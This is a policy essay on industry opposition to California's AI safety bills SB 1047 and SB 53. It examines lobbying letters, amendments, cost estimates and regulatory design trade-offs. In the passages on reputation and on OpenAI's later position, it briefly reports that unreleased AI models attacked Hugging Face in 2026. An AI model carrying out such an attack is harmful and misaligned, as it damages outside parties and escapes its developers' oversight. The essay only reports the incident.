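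Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain it well either. Anthropic listed among the bill's benefits that it made clear developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and that it tied their liability to the quality of their safety protocols. A company that mainly wanted to stay out of court would have asked lawmakers to remove these provisions. The letter is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that Anthropic cared most about discretion. Anthropic had offered its support in exchange for amendments, and would have looked unreliable if it had got many of them and not acknowledged them.

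OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener on the same day, six days after the amendments, to oppose the bill. In its letter, OpenAI (2024) didn't discuss the amendments or request others. Its main objection was that frontier models should be regulated federally. Anthropic agreed that national security might in theory be best left to the federal government, but didn't expect Congress to act in time.

A company that fears a state law will set a precedent for others would oppose even a mild one, so no amendment would satisfy it. The same could be true of a company that sincerely believes regulation should be federal. OpenAI had accepted three state laws by July 2026, which suggests that it did not hold this belief very firmly, though two more years without a federal law could have changed a sincere believer's mind.

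In its letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to four things in the bill: the threat of perjury, the Frontier Model Division's power to change who was covered, the burden on start-ups that modify other companies' models, and the possibility that a court would order a model's deletion. Within two weeks Wiener had changed the bill on all four points, although he moved the power to adjust the main threshold to another agency instead of removing it. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, called the amendments "window dressing", according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. If Casado spoke for the firm, those four objections can't explain why it stayed opposed.

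The trade associations didn't change their position either. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 41 votes to 9, as Ghaffary (2024) reported on 28 August. Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, then wrote to the governor that lawmakers had made the amendments in good faith but couldn't fix the bill's basic fault, which was that it regulated the development of models and not their misuse (R Street, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, 2024). They also objected that the Government Operations Agency could redefine which models the bill covered, a complaint Andreessen Horowitz had made about the Frontier Model Division.

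SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer electronics companies, wrote that the bill assumed standards for measuring AI risk that didn't exist. Meta had made the same point before the amendments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A coalition of 14 organisations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) acknowledged that the perjury provision had been removed but called this a change at the "edges". The coalition still objected to developers' liability for what others did with their models, the shutdown requirement, the duty to check cloud customers' identities, and wording it considered vague.

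The argument for federal regulation hardly changed either. SIIA (2024) and others made it in a letter to a Senate committee on 8 May, three months before the amendments, and it was still in the letters of late August and September.

### Why the test can't separate every reason

These groups may have cared about what lawmakers removed, even though they kept opposing the bill. Suppose a developer expected SB 1047 to cost it $60 million through legal exposure, $50 million through lost discretion and $40 million by encouraging stricter laws. If the amendments removed the entire $60 million, the developer would still expect to lose $90 million. In the earlier example, a firm fought a bill if its expected net loss was above $20 million, so this developer would keep fighting. An outsider would see no change and might conclude that legal exposure had never mattered.

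Suppose another developer has the same costs but expects to gain $100 million because the bill binds its competitors. Before the amendments, it has a net loss of $50 million, so it opposes the bill. After them, it has a net gain of $10 million and can support the bill. The two developers fear lawsuits equally, but only one changes sides. Anthropic's change of mind therefore shows what mattered to Anthropic, but doesn't show that OpenAI or Google had different fears.

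Lawmakers also made the amendments together, and some affected more than one possible reason for opposition. A penalty that applies before any harm occurs creates legal risk, but it also lets the attorney general decide which precautions are good enough. "Reasonable care" has a longer legal history than "reasonable assurance", and it may also be easier to satisfy. Lawmakers would have had to make the changes one at a time, and wait for responses to each, to show which ones mattered.

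Most of the later letters came two to four weeks after the amendments, so opponents had little time to change their minds. An association that has campaigned against a bill for months can't easily tell its members that the bill is now acceptable. Anthropic thought the bill's supporters were partly to blame for how much opposition it faced, because they hadn't taken the burden of its less important provisions seriously until very late.

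SB 53 offers a second test a year later. In September 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce had written that it would support "something similar" through an executive order or a new bill, perhaps based on federal safety standards. SB 53 had no audit or shutdown requirement and no duty to check cloud customers, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it much narrower than SB 1047. The Chamber still joined other associations in objecting to parts of it. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reports that the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

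Liability, audits and shutdowns can't explain opposition to a bill that doesn't include them. A general dislike of state AI laws, either on principle or because of what they might lead to, explains it better. But several large developers that fought SB 1047 in their own names didn't fight this bill that way. This suggests that SB 1047's stricter provisions mattered to them, unless they left the opposition to their trade associations.

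### Did opponents misread the bill?

Some opponents of SB 1047 may have feared duties that the bill didn't contain. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) examines four common claims about the bill.

Critics said that developers would have to guarantee that no use of their models could cause a catastrophe. The version they criticised required "reasonable assurance", which it explicitly defined as not requiring full or practical certainty. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, although only a deliberate lie counts as perjury. Others said that the bill applied to small businesses and academics, although it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of those models.

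The claim about the shutdown requirement had more basis in the text. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the requirement would destroy open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. A June amendment had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, but another phrase still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. A careful reader could therefore have shared Li's worry in July, but not in September, after the final amendments had removed the ambiguity by limiting the duty to copies the developer controlled.

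Firms can sincerely oppose a bill because of a false belief about it. A founder who thinks the bill carries even a small risk of prison has a strong reason to oppose it, even if the paperwork costs little. Such beliefs probably explain some of the start-ups' opposition, since few founders have time to read a long bill and many would have heard about it from their investors.

Misreading is a poor explanation for opposition from organisations with experienced lobbyists and lawyers. The California Chamber of Commerce was still accusing the bill of "demanding unrealistic guarantees" three weeks after lawmakers had adopted the standard of reasonable care. Its lawyers may have thought that a jury would treat any catastrophe as proof of carelessness, or the Chamber may have found "guarantee" a more effective word. In either case, it had not misread the bill. Correcting the false claims might therefore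 have won over some founders, but would probably have done little to change the associations' positions.

### Do firms judge by rules of thumb?

Executives may also oppose a bill without estimating its cost. The Regulatory Review's *Heuristics and Small Business Response to Regulation* describes a survey of 322 owners and managers of small manufacturing firms in the American Midwest, followed by interviews with eight of them. The public policy researchers Stuart Shapiro and Debra Borie-Holtz found that paperwork annoyed respondents far more than its cost would justify. New equipment was expensive but soon became routine, whereas they had to keep filling out forms that often seemed pointless.

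Many owners also based their view of regulation on one bad experience, such as a fine for something trivial, and stayed hostile for decades. Sometimes the experience was a competitor's. Owners often learned about new rules from business groups or online forums, where most comments were negative. Some blamed regulation for layoffs that the recession might have caused.

These habits could explain why a firm opposes a cheap rule even if the rule has no hidden cost. They probably matter less to a frontier developer, which can pay lawyers to work through a bill clause by clause, as Anthropic did. A founder or investor who had a bad experience with regulation, such as European privacy law, is more like the Midwestern manufacturers. Someone who relies on such a rule of thumb should react similarly to strict and mild bills, and executives with similar businesses should disagree if their past experiences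 differ. A survey could test both predictions, but the existing one covers small factories and relies on their owners' self-reports.

### Is the direct cost really small?

The opposition may be less puzzling if following the rules costs more than the estimates suggest. An estimate based on hours of paperwork leaves out the cost of delaying a product. At the hypothetical rate of $500 million a month used earlier, a one-week delay to a release costs a developer about $115 million. If a testing rule had a 2% chance each year of causing such a delay, the expected cost would be $2.3 million a year, which is more than the highest estimate for ten years of paperwork under the 2025 draft of the RAISE Act.

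Official estimates for other industries have similar gaps. According to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), American agencies estimating the costs of environmental rules usually count equipment and operating expenses, and sometimes waiting time. They usually leave out disrupted production, managers' attention, discouraged investment and slower innovation.

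Researchers can check the costs that agencies count by comparing the forecasts with what firms later spent. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, published version, 2000) makes this comparison for 28 rules, most of them about pollution or safety at work. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. The 1999 version, which covered 25 rules, counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or inside the agency's own margin of error.

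This record gives no particular reason to think that official estimates of direct costs are too low, but it doesn't show that complying usually costs less than expected. For federal environmental and workplace rules, agencies underestimated the cost of each unit of improvement, such as a ton of pollution removed, about as often as they overestimated it. Total costs came in below the forecasts largely because the rules achieved less than agencies had expected. Some firms didn't comply, and some had less pollution to remove than agencies had assumed. Unit costs were consistently lower than expected only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

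Harrington and colleagues left out industry's forecasts because firms have a reason to exaggerate. They cite a 1980 comparison of spending on pollution control in which industry's overestimates were somewhat larger than the government's. In the 1970s, the head of Firestone's plastics division warned that a strict limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride would lead to "economic disaster". Researchers later put the cost at about $20 million a year, and the price of the plastic rose by about 6%, according to The American Prospect.

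A low final cost doesn't prove that firms lied when they predicted a high one, because even an honest forecast may be wildly wrong. American officials once expected a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene to require the destruction of at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers adapted and only three cows had to be destroyed. Firms often don't look for a cheaper method until a rule forces them to, and if their protests delay the rule, they have more time to find one.

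The same comparison would be possible for SB 53 if developers disclosed how much the law has added to their spending since January 2026. It would show whether the estimates of direct cost were roughly right, but it wouldn't measure lost discretion or the fear of later laws, which don't appear in a compliance budget.

### Share prices, letters and interviews

Share prices can in principle reflect every kind of cost. If investors thought there was a 50% chance that Newsom would sign SB 1047, his veto should have raised a developer's value by half of what they expected the law to cost it. But as with SB 53, ordinary price movements would hide all but a very large effect. If a $2 trillion company gains or loses $20 billion on an ordinary day, the veto would have produced a rise twice that size only if investors had expected the law to cost the company $80 billion. Newsom also announced the veto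 on a Sunday, so Monday's prices reflected other news from the weekend too.

A clear price movement still wouldn't identify the reason for it. Researchers would have to compare companies that differ mainly in one respect, such as whether they publish their models' weights. There are only five to eight frontier developers, which is too few for this to work well.

Letters and public comments are easier to obtain. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used software to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But a company that cites little evidence could have any of the motives in the table.

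Counting how often each argument appears has the same weakness. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common justifications for the industry's influence were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These arguments may be common because they persuade people, rather than because they are the real reasons for the opposition. Counts can also include the same complaint twice. NVCA signed the California Chamber of Commerce's letter and six days later sent its own, with one sentence copied word for word and another nearly so. Counting the letters as two independent complaints about compliance costs would overstate how widely that worry was shared.

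Comparing what a company tells different audiences would be more informative. If it tells legislators that a bill will crush innovation and tells investors that the effect will be immaterial, at least one statement is misleading, probably the one to legislators, because the law punishes companies for misleading investors.

Researchers can also ask people who have watched the lobbying. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society. In 15 of them, experts said the industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. Most experts worried that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none, rather than to strict rules that protect large companies from competition. But most didn't think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

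The experts suggested several motives, including keeping the regulatory burden low, making rules predictable, preserving the freedom to research and deploy AI, and looking good. These match four of the explanations in the table, so the interviews do little to narrow the list. Wei and colleagues didn't contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so outsiders were guessing at the companies' reasons. They also finished the interviews in February 2024, before most of the fight over SB 1047.

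Internal documents would be the best evidence, because executives have less reason to choose persuasive arguments when they write to one another. Outsiders seldom see these documents except through lawsuits. Washington State's lawsuit over food labels revealed that an executive wanted to shield companies from criticism, a motive unlikely to appear in a letter to voters. No comparable documents about the campaign against SB 1047 have become public.

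## Would cheaper compliance or a different design reduce the opposition?

Making compliance cheaper does little to reduce a firm's opposition when most of a rule's costs are indirect. In the opening example, a rule cost a firm $2 million to follow and $100 million in indirect costs, so a $1 million campaign that lowered the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points was worth $5.1 million to the firm. If the state paid for all the compliance work, the campaign would still be worth $5 million. Halving the indirect costs instead would lower its value to $2.6 million. The firm would still fight in either case, because the campaign would be worth more than the $1 million it cost.

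### When cutting the direct cost works

This reasoning fails if the direct cost is larger than it looks. Suppose the rule costs $60 million to follow, because the tests use a lot of computing power, and the indirect costs are only $10 million. The campaign is then worth $3.5 million to the firm. Free compliance would reduce that to $0.5 million, and the firm would drop the campaign.

A small saving can also change the decision of a firm that is close to indifferent. With $2 million in direct costs and $19 million in indirect costs, the campaign is worth $1.05 million, barely more than it costs. Making compliance free reduces that value to $0.95 million, so the campaign is no longer worth running.

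Small savings on compliance have the most effect on cheap forms of opposition. A $5,000 letter that lowers a bill's chances by half a percentage point is worth sending if the firm expects the bill to cost it more than $1 million. A firm that faces no indirect costs would therefore send the letter if compliance cost $2 million, but not if it cost $900,000. Cheaper compliance could reduce the number of companies that sign letters without stopping those that pay for serious campaigns.

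Cheaper compliance could also reduce support for a bill. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each earned $20 million a year more by skipping safety tests, so both wanted a law requiring both to test. If a new method made the tests $25 million a year cheaper, both would run them without a law. Neither would then need a law to bind the other, but a law would still impose indirect costs on both.

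### What cheaper safety techniques could change

A technique that makes a model safer can save a developer far more in indirect costs than in compliance costs. In the earlier liability example, a law on risk assessments added $100 million to a developer's expected damages over ten years. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would halve that added cost. The developer would save $50 million, 25 times what it would save if the state abolished $2 million of paperwork.

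Preventing an accident also prevents the laws that would follow it. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the last committee hearing on SB 53, records Senator Scott Wiener arguing that if legislators did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could stifle innovation.

A cheap technique can also give companies less reason to fear a vague rule. In the earlier example, a product that cost 100 would pay 150 if officials read a rule leniently but only 70 if they read it strictly. Suppose a new safeguard that costs 5 satisfies even the strict reading. The product then pays at least 145, so the company invests at once and expects a profit of 47.5. The vague rule now costs the company 2.5, compared with 27.3 or 40 before, even though the company may have to spend more on compliance.

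Once a precaution is cheap, however, courts may expect everyone to take it. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court thought they were cheap enough that a careful company would have supplied them. A cheap safeguard therefore gives the developers that adopt it a clearer standard to meet, but it also makes developers easier to sue if they don't adopt it.

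Cheaper techniques would also make later rules less costly. If a mild law raises the chance of a $1 billion strict law by three percentage points, its precedent effect is $30 million. If new techniques cut the cost of the strict law to $300 million, the effect falls to $9 million, below the $20 million needed to make the hypothetical campaign worthwhile.

But legislators may respond to cheaper techniques by requiring more. If the mild law now raises the strict law's chance of passing by ten percentage points instead of three, because the strict law has become more affordable, the precedent effect is $30 million again. Some laws, such as the US Clean Water Act of 1972, tie many pollution limits to the best technology an industry can afford, so a cheaper filter can lead to a stricter limit.

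Something similar happened with safety frameworks. Requiring them added little cost because developers already wrote them, and Illinois then required audits of whether developers follow them. After seeing this, a developer might hesitate to publish its next inexpensive safeguard. But stricter rules at the same cost benefit the public, so legislators have little reason to promise not to ask for more.

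### Matching the design to the concern

Legislators can also write a rule in a way that reduces its indirect costs, but each of the usual methods takes something away from the people the rule protects.

| Concern | Design choice | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Precise definitions and official guidance | Coverage of dangerous models that fall just outside the definition |
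| Lost discretion | A right to revise the framework, with notice | Promises that hold when they become expensive |
| Precedent | An expiry date, or preemption | Protection that lasts by default, or other governments' power to do more |
| Legal exposure | A safe harbour | Compensation for some victims, and pressure to do more than the rule requires |
| Reputation | Confidential filing | Outsiders' ability to check what a developer says |

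SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is precise enough that a developer can work out before training whether the law will cover a model. An early version let the attorney general update the definition, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. This change makes the law more predictable for developers. But as training becomes more efficient, a model may become dangerous with less computing power, and the public will then have to wait for the legislature to act. Precise rules can also take away developers' discretion. Legislators could make "reasonable care" clearer by listing the tests a developer must run, but Anthropic didn't want that in 2024.

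The right to revise a promise nearly eliminates its cost. In the earlier example, a promise to finish safety tests before each launch cost a developer $50 million a year because the tests sometimes delayed a launch. A developer that can rewrite the promise can avoid the delay, but the public then loses the benefit of the tests. SB 53 gives developers 30 days after making a change to publish and justify it, so a change can take effect before anyone outside the company knows. If developers had to announce changes 30 days in advance, employees and officials would have time to object, but a developer might lose a month when it most wanted to hurry.

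An expiry date makes it easier to stop one regulation from leading to stricter ones. Charles Krauthammer had hoped the federal ban on assault weapons would get Americans used to stricter measures, but the ban had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. Its opponents only had to block its renewal. But an AI law could lapse the same way while models were becoming more dangerous. An expiry date in California also wouldn't stop other states from copying the law in the meantime.

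SB 53 instead offers limited preemption by barring cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. This is of little value to developers, because the stricter laws they fear are more likely to come from Congress or other states, which California can't restrain.

The safe harbour that OpenAI proposed in August 2025 would have done more for developers by letting European or federal commitments count as compliance. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (2025), a critical essay on the proposal, distinguishes harmonisation from substitution. Governments harmonise rules when they share definitions and forms but each keeps the power to enforce them. OpenAI was asking for substitution, in which compliance elsewhere would have replaced compliance in California. The essay points out that the EU code mostly has developers give information to regulators and customers and leaves publication optional,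 so Californians could have lost the published frameworks that were the bill's main purpose.

A milder form of protection is a right to cure, which gives a company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty. Trade associations asked for at least 60 days. A cure period would be reasonable when a developer forgot to upload a document, but a developer could also use it to deliberately publish nothing until the state complained. It also makes no sense when a developer has already released a model without the tests it promised, because nobody can undo the weeks in which people used it.

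Letters about AI bills rarely complain about reputation, but one from the association Chamber of Progress, reproduced by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), warned that detailed public reports would raise "legal and reputational risks associated with even speculative harms". Lawmakers partly addressed this concern. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but they no longer have to publish those assessments. The public therefore knows less about unreleased models, some of which attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

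A developer may have several of these concerns at once, so one concession can achieve little. The developer in the earlier example expected SB 1047 to cost it $150 million in three different ways. Legislators would have to remove more than $130 million of that to bring its expected loss below $20 million, so they could give up a good deal of public protection and still face the same campaign.

### What California gave up in SB 53

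SB 53 is an example of this kind of bargaining. In May 2025 the state Senate passed an early version that did not require developers to publish safety documents. Wiener added that requirement in July and called the text a "working draft", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On 16 July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly outside audits and exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue. The audits would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

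Lawmakers then weakened the bill twice, first in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee on 29 August and then on the Assembly floor on 5 September.

| Provision | July 2025 | Final law | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | 29 August |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | 29 August |
| Largest penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Probably 5 September |
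| Equivalent federal standards | Not accepted | The emergency office may accept them | Probably 5 September |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Confidential summaries | 5 September |
| Attorney general's power to redefine who is covered | Yes | No | 5 September |

The evidence for the two uncertain dates is fairly good. Wiener listed the $1 million penalty when he explained the floor amendments to the committee. The emergency office, which decides whether to accept a federal standard, had no role in the 2 September version, according to a California Legislature summary (2025).

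The public lost little from the federal provision, because the office can accept only federal standards that are at least as strict as California's and are meant to deal with catastrophic risk. Neither a voluntary agreement with a federal agency nor the European code would qualify, so OpenAI got much less than it had asked for.

Raising the revenue threshold weakened the bill more, because developers with between $100 million and $500 million in revenue no longer had to publish a safety framework. But the 5 September amendments also required every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its models.

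### Did the opponents soften?

The opponents' formal positions didn't change. In July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations opposed it unless amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the same positions in September. It warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest text, but the California Chamber of Commerce and its two co-signatories did discuss the 5 September amendments in their letter. They thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asked for further changes.

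The associations even objected to some of the concessions. After lawmakers raised the revenue threshold, the associations complained that it left out small developers of dangerous models. Lawmakers had also made the internal risk assessments confidential, but the associations warned that hackers might steal them from the emergency office. They also thought a quarterly schedule was unnecessary, although the bill let a developer propose a different one.

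Their complaint about the penalty is easier to understand. Fines in the earlier text started at $10,000 for a minor breach and reached $10 million only for repeated, knowing violations that created a catastrophic risk. The new text capped all fines at $1 million and based the amount on how serious the violation was. This cut the largest possible fine by 90% but, at least in theory, raised the maximum fine for a small mistake. Even a developer that expected a 10% chance of the top fine would save only $0.9 million on average from the cut.

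Lawmakers' decision to drop the audits is the closest thing to a real test of cheaper compliance. If each audit had cost $1 million (an invented figure), a developer would have paid $6 million for six audits in the law's first ten years, more than three times the highest estimate of the paperwork cost under New York's 2025 draft. Yet the associations kept opposing the bill after the audits were dropped. The test is imperfect because the first audit was more than four years away and lawmakers changed many other provisions at about the same time. "Oppose unless amended" is also a bargaining position. An association that declares itself satisfied can't ask for anything else, so it has a reason to keep objecting until the final vote even if its members expect to lose very little.

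How hard opponents fight may be a better measure of opposition than their formal positions. In early September, Transformer reported that the industry was less vocal than it had been over SB 1047 and was raising most of its objections privately in Wiener's office. At the hearing on 11 September, the California Chamber of Commerce's lobbyist said she would keep it "very brief", and the other associations simply agreed with her. Assemblymember Diane Dixon asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. The concessions may explain part of this silence, because OpenAI had asked Newsom for its safe harbour while the stricter July version was still pending. But SB 53 was also much narrower than SB 1047 from the start.

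The concessions may have helped more with Governor Newsom. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested groups. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7, the Senate passed it by 29 to 8, and Newsom then signed it. The Senate had passed the May version by 37 to 0, but that version required much less of developers, so the extra votes against the final bill don't show that the concessions increased opposition.

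Within a year, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53, but only after the Hugging Face attack. Its change of position therefore probably had little to do with cheaper compliance or milder drafting.

California has fewer ways to find out whether developers follow their frameworks. Transformer noted that without audits, catching a violation depends almost entirely on insiders speaking up. The September amendments also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so outside testers who discover a violation have less protection than employees who do.

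The developers didn't escape audits for long. Illinois will require them from January 2028, two years earlier than the duty that California dropped.
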